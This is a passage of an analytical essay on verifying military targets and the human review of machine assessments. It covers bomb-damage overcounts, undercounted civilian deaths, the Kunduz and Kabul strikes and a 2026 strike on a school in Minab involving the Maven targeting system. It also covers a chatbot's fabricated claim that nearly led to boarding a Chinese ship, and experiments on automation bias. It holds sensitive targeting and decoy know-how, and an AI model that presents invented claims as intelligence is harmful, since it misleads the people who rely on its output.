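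Part of the gap arises because NATO counted strikes and the survey team counted wrecks. NATO considered a strike successful if a weapon landed on what appeared to be a valid target, so a tank that lost a track and drove away after repairs would appear only in NATO's figure. The survey's 26 is therefore a minimum. If all 67 other strikes hit real tanks, the survey missed 72 percent of the tanks that NATO hit. If none did, NATO's revised figure was 3.6 times the true number. RAND's study describes the damage as uncertain but relatively modest, and the lack of debris and drag marks also suggests that the true number is nearer the lower count.

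### Claims from Ukraine and Iran

Independent investigators have rarely been able to make a similar survey in recent wars, because the sites are usually in enemy territory. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones launched from trucks inside Russia attacked bombers at several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but two US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The figures differed this much even though large aircraft parked in the open are among the easiest targets to count from space. Neither figure came from an inspection of the bases.

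Later that month, the United States bombed Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, which is inside a mountain. President Trump said the attack had obliterated Iran's main enrichment sites, but a leaked early assessment by US military intelligence suggested it had delayed the nuclear programme by only months. Satellite images showed holes in the mountain but not the halls underneath, and international inspectors did not enter the plant in the following months.

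Ukraine gives its drone units points for hits they record on video, which they can exchange for equipment. Video is better evidence than a pilot's memory. But a burning decoy can look much like a burning truck, and the unit benefits if the reviewers count the decoy as a truck.

### Air strikes around Mosul and in Raqqa

*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) makes a similar comparison for civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State. The two journalists examined every air strike they could identify from the period of Islamic State rule in three areas of northern Iraq: the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and the Aden neighbourhood of eastern Mosul.

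They compared satellite images from before and after the attacks, and left out buildings damaged by demolition or ground fighting. At the remaining 103 sites, they searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of fighters. They interviewed hundreds of people and checked every reported death with local officials. Analysts from the American-led coalition then compared the sites' coordinates with their log of strikes.

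The analysts classified 30 of the sites as probable coalition strikes because each was within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike. Six of those 30 strikes had killed civilians, at least 21 in all. Widening the limit to 600 metres gave 65 strikes, of which 15 had killed at least 54 civilians. With either limit, about one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate the analysts found on the ground was 31 times as high.

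Thirty strikes is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent, though 10 percent would still be some 15 times the coalition's figure. A bigger problem is that all the sites were in built-up areas, while the coalition's total presumably includes strikes in open country, so the ratio of 31 may be too high for Iraq as a whole. On the other hand, the sample leaves out western Mosul, which may have suffered the most civilian deaths of the war.

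The coalition's record at the same sites is better evidence. In *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview by the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, Khan says the coalition had acknowledged none of the 21 deaths at the 30 probable sites. Its strike log also contained errors. The coalition had published a video of a direct hit on Qaiyara's water plant, but analysts thought it unlikely that it had bombed the plant, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away.

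The gap was also large in Raqqa, the Syrian city that the coalition and its local allies took from Islamic State in 2017. Amnesty International and Airwars combined site visits with reports from many other sources and counted more than 1,600 civilians reportedly killed by coalition attacks. The coalition had admitted to 159 and said it did not investigate on site, according to Airwars. The larger count relies partly on reports gathered remotely, but Amnesty had verified 641 deaths on the ground, four times the coalition's figure.

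Khan and Gopal still needed satellite images to find the sites and coalition videos to correct the log. Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, told them that ground truth takes "a combination of both".

### What aerial video cannot show

An overhead camera does not record people under a roof. In Qaiyara, seven children hid beneath a staircase when they heard aircraft, and someone watching from above would have seen only the house. A strike brought the staircase down on them, and two died.

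People who stay indoors are also easy to overlook. In September 2015, the coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul and killed four members of their family. A drone had filmed Razzo's house for a total of 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw men opening a gate but no women or children, and took this as consistent with an Islamic State headquarters. The coalition's intelligence source had apparently confused the property with a nearby compound that the group had once occupied. Outdated information apparently also contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

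But women rarely went out under Islamic State rule, and the drone filmed mostly in the afternoon heat. Suppose a woman came into view at a house where women lived once every ten hours on average. The chance of seeing no women there in 95 minutes would be e^(−95/600), or about 85 percent, compared with 100 percent at a headquarters with no women. An analyst who was 50 percent confident that the house was a headquarters before watching the footage should have been only about 54 percent confident afterward.

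For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Khan (2021) later reviewed the military's own casualty files. The mistakes she described in WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* included observers taking an elderly woman for a male fighter, and a child being dragged into a building for a "heavy object." A sharper picture might have prevented some of these errors, but an analyst could not have learned from it why no women were visible in Razzo's yard.

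### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016), which ran the hospital. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban supposedly held. They had moved the aircraft out of its normal orbit because they believed somebody had fired a missile at it. The move made some of its targeting systems less accurate, so the correct coordinates led them to an open field.

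The crew then searched for a building that matched a description an American controller on the ground had relayed from Afghan forces. They settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target. One crew member warned that it might be the wrong building. *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) reports that the crew asked the ground team about the large complex and received confirmation within 15 seconds.

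When the gunship returned to its original orbit, its equipment showed the intended building. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack* reports that the crew "remained fixated on the physical description". The hospital was in the US military's database of places not to attack, but the crew had been diverted from another mission without a briefing on the hospital's location.

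The Kunduz hospital strike is good evidence against trusting a second-hand description over a coordinate, but not against direct observation. No American personnel were within sight of the hospital when Afghan forces requested the strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report on Afghan hospital attack ‘shocking,’ medical group says* (2015). The crew watched through sensors and the controller relied on what others told him, whereas somebody standing at the gate would probably have recognised a hospital.

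American analysts had much more time before the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021. Three days after a suicide bomber killed at least 182 people at the airport, they followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours. The driver worked for an aid organisation, but they believed he was preparing another attack. A US missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the footage as fuzzy, hard to interpret in real time and open to confirmation bias.

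Many hours of video did little to help analysts who had already decided what the driver was doing. Witnesses at the scene soon disputed the official account, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake about three weeks later.

### Soldiers who fire on their own side

The US Department of Defense attributed 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent, to friendly fire. Ground forces caused 24 of these deaths and aircraft caused 11. The figures don't include how many times each fired at a correctly identified enemy, so they don't prove that crews on the ground were less accurate than pilots.

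The 24 percent is also a poor measure of how often soldiers misidentify people, because it depends on how many Americans the enemy kills. The other 113 Americans died from enemy action. If that number had been ten times as high, the same 35 deaths would have been only 3 percent of the total.

Some of these errors were made using sensors rather than the naked eye. Many tank crews were using thermal sights at night, which showed another tank only as a warm shape. The death of the American soldier Pat Tillman in Afghanistan in 2004 is a clearer case of direct observation going wrong. Members of his own platoon saw an allied Afghan soldier near him, mistook the man for an enemy and opened fire.

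### What people on the ground miss

To see a truck directly, an observer generally has to go where its crew can see him. In Ukraine, drones monitor the ground for many kilometres on both sides of the front, so a commander who sends a patrol to check whether a vehicle is a plywood decoy may lose soldiers.

Distance also limits what an observer can see. A person with good eyesight can distinguish details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, which is about 30 centimetres at one kilometre. Binoculars that magnify eight times reduce this to about 4 centimetres, which is enough to count a truck's wheels but perhaps not to tell painted plywood from steel. An observer without a rangefinder who misjudges the distance by 20 percent will report the truck 200 metres from where it is.

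People nearby can be deceived too. The false radio call at Pokrovsk fooled Russians who were close to the trench. In Kunduz, Afghan forces close to the fighting supplied the description that the crew matched to the hospital. A commander usually receives only a report of what a ground observer saw, and each person who passes it on can lose or distort a detail.

An accurate report can also become outdated before anyone acts on it. An Iraqi official walking through Qaiyara saw an Islamic State mortar under some trees and sent its coordinates to the coalition. By the time the coalition acted, somebody had moved the mortar. The strike killed five members of a family who lived nearby.

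That case also shows a limit of investigating strikes afterward. Khan and Gopal found no Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that killed civilians. If they had not located the official, they would have found no trace of the mortar months later. Some of the other strikes with no apparent target may also have followed a correct observation of something that had since moved.

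## Whether operators question what the machine shows them

One crew member over Kunduz suspected that the gunship had found the wrong building, but the crew fired anyway. A person in charge of an attack prevents mistakes only if they question the target and can stop the attack. People often accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. They also sometimes misread or reject correct output. In the deadliest recent American case, satellites had photographed the site accurately for years, but a database entry about it had been out of date for almost a decade.

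### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian authorities put the toll at 168, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). RUSI puts it at nearly 200.

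The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They describe a series of smaller failures that began years before the war.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside it. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. But American records still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

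An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

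The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the play markings had already been visible for a year. Newer pictures might not have helped unless somebody checked whether the old label still matched them.

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the strikes, prepared its target lists with Maven, Palantir's decision-support system. Work that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts took several minutes. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether Claude suggested the school. The site went into Maven with its old classification and became a recommended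 target for the first day.

Preparing a target list faster doesn't make its entries more accurate. If one entry in 200 is out of date, a list of 100 has about a 39 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a list of 1,000 contains five errors on average.

Targets normally pass through several more stages, which may involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Suppose six people review a target and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing that it is a school. If they check independently, the chance that all six miss it is about 1.6 percent. If they all rely on the same database entry, that chance could be as high as 50 percent.

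The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, but the officials could not explain why staff expected this. CNN's sources, quoted by The New Arab, said instead that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency".

Both accounts could be true, since they may concern different software or different staff. If staff relied on a safeguard that didn't exist, Palantir could build it, but if they ignored one that did, more alerts might achieve little. American target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If many Iranian entries were as old, staff would have seen such alerts constantly and may have learned to ignore them, as operators did in one of GAO's tests.

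The officials said that nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, partly because the teams had been cut and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. The Biden administration had expanded these teams after the Kabul drone strike of 2021, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut several of them by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Such a review was routine but not mandatory. It might have exposed the error, since the teams map where civilians live and gather, but the officials were unsure whether it would have.

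It is also unclear whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Maven project, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that staff who use tools like Maven often form an idea of what the tool does that differs from the contract. Palantir has since built functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was technically feasible, but not that it would have caught the error in Minab.

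In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission believes the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. According to Shalev, the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so they probably had little access to the planners' records.

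The mission also said that American forces relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation mentioned only the old classification. If the mission is right, the planners had a second mistaken reason to attack the building, and correcting the database might not have prevented the attack.

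None of these accounts reports hacking, spoofing or a decoy. But much of the story comes from unnamed people, some of whom may prefer to blame software, staff cuts or their superiors. The Pentagon's report could answer several of these questions. It was nearly finished by October, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay it. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news digest that cites The Atlantic, said the causes were still officially unexplained on 22 November.

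### A chatbot's claim about a Chinese ship

During the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of something a chatbot had made up, according to four anonymous sources cited by CNN on 18 September. Other outlets repeated CNN's report, so all the coverage counts as one source. Centcom did not immediately comment.

According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot's answer, which drew on classified and public material, wrongly stated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst didn't notice the mistake and used AI again to format the claim as an intelligence report. The result looked like any other report, so commanders treated it as one. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding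 teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation.

The formatting made the error harder to catch. An officer who saw the original conversation would have known that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion and might have asked for the manifest. The finished report gave its readers no such reason for doubt. The incident also shows how a false claim can gain authority as it moves up a chain of command, even though no one has added evidence.

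The officials had time to stop the operation because ships move slowly and the interception had to be prepared. They also examined how the analyst had reached the report's conclusion, but only after the operation was well under way, so this was more a narrow escape than proof of a reliable safeguard. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military had no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

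### Crews who trusted Patriot

Operators sometimes have no time to trace the source of what a machine shows them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American crews using Patriot, an air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot computer classified one of them, a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

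A British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew could not see the wider air traffic. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats instead of false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course.

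The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was tracking the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody died. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board also noted that friendly aircraft had often come within view of Patriot radars. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and even a fatal error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three shootdowns. A test of 10,000 passing aircraft would probably not have revealed such an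 error.

### The Vincennes crew misread largely correct data

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made a different mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The captain fired about seven minutes later.

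The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. One crew member probably picked up a military code from another aircraft at the airport, because the equipment was still set to listen there. An officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner. The captain acknowledged this but didn't change his assessment.

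The US Navy's investigation attributed the errors largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. The design of the displays may also have contributed. They showed altitude as a number without making it obvious whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in the middle of a battle. Automation bias explains little of the errors, because the crew would have done better to believe the computer's record of the flight.

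Fear of making the opposite mistake also influenced the crew. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles at another American ship, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had detected the jet but had not defended the ship in time.

### Why Petrov doubted the satellites

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radars did not confirm the warning, which was false. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the satellites' infrared sensors.

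The missing radar confirmation was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm, because even in a real attack, missiles launched from America would have stayed below the radars' horizon for several minutes. Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected a real attack to involve many more than five missiles, and as an engineer familiar with the warning system, he knew its builders had rushed it into service.

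The rarity of nuclear attacks also supported Petrov's doubts. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites produced a false alarm of this kind once in 1,000 nights. Even if they never missed an attack, the chance that an alarm was real would be only about 1 percent. Petrov could not have known these probabilities, and he later said he had thought the odds were about even.

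Petrov's case shows that a person can reject an alarming and apparently precise computer message within minutes if he knows why it might be wrong. He may not have prevented a nuclear war on his own, as people sometimes claim, because he didn't control any missiles and his superiors might have dismissed the warning themselves. Much of the story also comes from interviews he gave years later.

### Experiments on automation bias

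Famous cases cannot show how common automation bias is, because nobody writes about the thousands of times an operator correctly accepts or rejects a warning. Experiments can measure it, but they usually use volunteers who have nothing at stake.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually warned them of important events, and the rest relied only on the instruments. When the computer failed to give a warning, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Students also followed the computer's wrong recommendations when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it, because they either did not look at the instruments or gave them too little weight.

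*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports a more recent experiment that simulated drone attacks. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, identified it from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in most cases. Their initial answers were correct about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers only about half the time, no better than guessing.

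The researchers deliberately made the task difficult, and participants could not look at the images again. Someone with only a vague memory of an image may reasonably listen to a partner who seems sure. Even so, many participants gave up an answer they had already committed to, which is a problem for procedures in which officers form an opinion before they see the machine's.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was, and measured each participant's knowledge of and experience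 with AI.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most. Participants' decisions also depended on how difficult the task was, how overconfident they were and how the adviser was described.

These results suggest that a brief introduction to AI could make an officer trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people different levels of knowledge. Those who knew more about AI may also have differed in age, education or confidence, so the experiment doesn't prove that one person's trust would follow the same curve during training. The participants were also members of the public, who had no experience of the consequences of shooting down the wrong aircraft.

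*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies from fields such as medicine and public administration. It finds that people's expertise, their knowledge of AI and the effort needed to verify an answer all affect how readily they accept it. Explanations from the machine don't always help, and complicated or misleading ones can increase misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced staff. An officer who reads that the software identified a launcher "because of its wheels and outline" may feel reassured, although a good decoy has the same wheels and outline.

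Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that people need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop. Image analysts do different work, but their skill also depends on practice.

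### Rejecting a machine that is right

Operators can doubt their sensors too much. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft on a new radar set. They reported it to an officer, who assumed it was a flight of American bombers due from California and told them not to worry. His explanation was plausible and he had little experience of radar, so his doubts seemed reasonable to him. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

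People also tend to lose confidence in a machine after watching it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. An operator who has just had three alarms turn out to be decoys may therefore dismiss a fourth that is real.

Suppose officers review 1,000 proposed targets, of which 20 are wrong. They catch 80 percent of the wrong ones but also reject 5 percent of the correct ones. They will therefore reject 16 wrong targets and 49 correct ones, and approve the remaining four wrong ones. Whether this is a good result depends on how much harm a mistaken rejection does. The attacker can usually strike a fixed building the next day, so 49 delays may be acceptable if they prevent 16 mistaken attacks, but a ship's crew that wrongly rejects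 a missile warning may be killed within a minute.

Human review can also make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. For example, a human may add little to a computer that calculates an incoming missile's path, but a great deal to software that decides whether a walled building is a school. However, most of the experiments had no enemy trying to deceive the AI, and an AI that outperforms people in an ordinary test may do worse than them when an enemy uses decoys designed to fool it.

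### When people catch errors

People who have time to check don't necessarily use it. The Patriot crew had only a minute, but in Minab the military had seven years between the analyst's note and the strike, and the school could not move. Staff spent the final days preparing many targets quickly, when it might have been more useful to spend longer examining the buildings near homes or playgrounds. A system that saves staff hours of work could give them time to do that, but commanders may use the time to attack more targets instead.

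Information from a separate source helps only if it reaches the person deciding. Petrov could see that the radars had not confirmed the launches, while the Patriot crew had no link to the wider air picture. The analyst's note about Minab would probably have been enough to stop the strike, but it was in the wrong system. Even a connected system may not be enough, since the students ignored instruments that were accurate. People seem more likely to use contrary evidence if they have to look for it before approving an attack than if it is displayed in a corner of the screen.

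Someone also needs the authority to stop an operation and a practical way to use it. The officials who questioned the report on the Chinese ship could halt the boarding. The crew member over Kunduz and the officer aboard the Vincennes could only voice their doubts to others, who continued. At Minab, the people best placed to ask about civilians had no part in the planning. Even officers with the authority to stop may not use it if they expect to be punished for delaying an attack but not for approving a bad target.

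Knowing how a particular system fails is more useful than general knowledge of AI. Petrov knew the satellites were new and unreliable. The Patriot crew's training had not prepared them for the false alarm they faced, and some Centcom staff believed that Maven checked the age of its data. Officers who know that it doesn't can check the date themselves. If they have learned only that "AI makes mistakes", they won't know what to check and may doubt the accurate parts of the picture instead.

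These conditions are harder to meet when an enemy is trying to hide the error. The false satellite warning looked odd to Petrov because it showed only five missiles, and a deceiver who knew what he expected would have shown hundreds. An intruder who has read an army's procedures can give a false target a recent date, a plausible history and a second report that appears to confirm it, so a careful officer may check everything on the screen and still approve the attack.

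## How to verify an assessment, and what to do when a sensor is suspect

A false picture can pass every check an officer makes on the screen, so the officer needs evidence from somewhere else before approving an attack. The law requires commanders to check a target as far as circumstances allow, but it doesn't set a method or a required percentage of certainty. Military doctrine supplies some of the method, and the rest has to come from working out which errors a second look could expose.

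### What the rules require, and of whom

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) both describe the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the treaty.

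The word "feasible" doesn't specify how much danger a patrol must accept to inspect a truck, or whether a commander must recall a drone from another task. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it said the word meant what is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Just Security says that feasibility depends on the surroundings, the time available and the army's resources. An army with spare drones must therefore do more to meet the same duty than an army without any. Just Security argues that the duty at least requires reasonably current data, particularly for a fixed building that the attacker can photograph freely, like the school in Minab.

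If an attacker doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is serving a military purpose, Article 52 requires them to presume that it isn't. The article doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, and it gives less guidance on a truck, which could belong to anyone. The Pentagon long disputed that customary law included such a presumption. In 2023 it revised its law of war manual to direct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

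American rules of engagement have also commonly required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that an object is a legitimate military target. The definition doesn't set a percentage. After the mistaken Kabul drone strike of 2021, General Mark Milley said the commanders had reasonable certainty that the target was valid. The standard concerns what an officer reasonably believes, so an officer can meet it and still be wrong. According to Just Security, the United States considers an attack lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith view of the target, but not if that view is sincere but negligent.

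The newest text, on autonomous weapons, is not binding. Government experts meeting in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on it by consensus on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. However, the final version omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC (2026) had supported these requirements to help put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

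The United States and Russia also secured the removal of a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. IANS was relaying a Washington Post report based on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks. If the report is right, the text calls for human judgment but does not clearly require anyone to review each target.

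Governments already interpret the text differently. Türkiye said the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In the same session, the chair said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the weapon's users have determined themselves, such as a formation they identified. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a category, such as trucks, still meets the text's description of an autonomous weapon. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should decide on the forms of human control.

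In November, the convention's members extended the talks until 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. For now, the duty to verify a target comes from the older law.

### How doctrine checks a target before and after an attack

The American targeting cycle has six phases: setting the commander's objectives, developing targets, analysing the available weapons, deciding and assigning forces, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Most verification belongs in the second phase. According to Just Security, doctrine requires staff to use current data and review intelligence from all sources, so they may not accept a database label without checking it. Military lawyers also review the targets, but a lawyer who receives the same outdated label cannot spot the error.

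This process suits targets that an army knows about days in advance. When troops ask for an air strike during a fight, much of the checking falls to a controller on the ground. American doctrine distinguishes three types of control:

- In Type 1, the controller must see both the aircraft and the target for each attack.
- In Type 2, the controller directs each attack but can't see the aircraft, the target or either of them, and may depend on another observer or on video.
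- In Type 3, the controller clears several attacks in one engagement, within stated restrictions.

A controller on the ground doesn't guarantee that anyone can see the target, as the Kunduz hospital strike showed. The aircrew reads the target's location and elevation back to the controller, which catches a misheard digit but doesn't catch an accurate coordinate for the wrong building.

American doctrine divides the assessment of battle damage after an attack into three phases. The first concerns physical damage, such as a hole in a launcher's roof, and often relies on a single source. In the second, analysts use more sources to judge whether the launcher can still fire. The third concerns the larger system, such as whether the rocket battery can still operate without that launcher. Each phase requires evidence that the previous one didn't. The satellite pictures of Fordow, for example, provided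 evidence only for the first phase.

All three phases can go wrong if the target was never real. A shattered plywood decoy of a launcher has physical damage and will never fire, so an analyst who doesn't ask what it was made of may record a success. An observer or a low-flying drone can check this by looking for metal fragments, spilled fuel or a crew. Relying only on the source that found the target to assess the result is also risky, because a drone with the wrong coordinates in its memory may return to a farmhouse that was hit by mistake and film real damage there.

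Damage may also need to be assessed between strikes on the same place. Just Security asks whether anyone at Minab checked the result of the first missile before the next ones struck, or whether the sequence had been set in advance.

### A procedure for checking an assessment

The following procedure draws on the legal duties, American doctrine and the failures in the cases above. No single rulebook contains it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

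1. State the claim and what would disprove it. "There is a launcher by the trees" usually includes four claims: the object is a launcher, the coordinates are right, it is still there, and no civilians are nearby. If each is 90 percent likely and they are unrelated, all four are true only about 66 percent of the time. Washing on a line would count against the last claim, and a river where the map shows a road would count against the second.

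2. Date every input. The date that matters is when somebody or something observed the site, not when the report was written or copied. If 1 percent of the buildings on a list change their use each year, nearly 10 percent of ten-year-old labels are wrong. A launcher may leave within minutes. Labels should therefore expire after a period that depends on the type of object.

3. Trace each input to its origin. The trail should end at a sensor, a witness or an original document. If it ends at a chatbot's answer or an unsigned summary, the input should carry no weight until somebody finds what lies behind it. Inputs with the same origin count once.

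4. Seek an independent source for the claim in doubt. A second drone may be independent on the location but not on what the object is.

5. Obtain direct observation where possible. An officer should ask "What is beside the trees?" instead of "Can you see the launcher?", because the second question tells the observer what to expect. The observer should report the distance, the time and which parts of the site are hidden from view.

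6. Record disagreement. If one analyst is 95 percent sure and another 25 percent, an average of 60 percent hides the most useful fact, which is that they disagree. The record should state which claim is in dispute and what would settle it. It should also stay attached to the target, so that it reaches the person who approves the attack.

7. Recheck just before acting. Suppose launchers leave at random times after an average stay of two hours. One seen half an hour ago then has a 78 percent chance of still being there. The final look should concentrate on whatever is most likely to have changed, including whether civilians have arrived, and somebody must still be able to stop the attack.

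Several of these steps take few resources. Tracking dates and origins mostly requires keeping records, and software could display them beside every target. Getting an independent source and observing directly take more, so it is worth calculating what they add.

### What a second observer adds

In the valley with 10 launchers and 90 decoys, the model raised 36 alarms, of which 9 were launchers and 27 were decoys. Each alarm therefore had a 25 percent chance of being real. Suppose an independent observer inspects all 36 objects and confirms 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the decoys:

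- Launchers confirmed: 9 × 0.90 = 8.1
- Decoys confirmed: 27 × 0.10 = 2.7
- Share of confirmed objects that are real: 8.1 ÷ 10.8 = 75 percent

The general rule uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

New odds = old odds × (share of launchers confirmed ÷ share of decoys confirmed)

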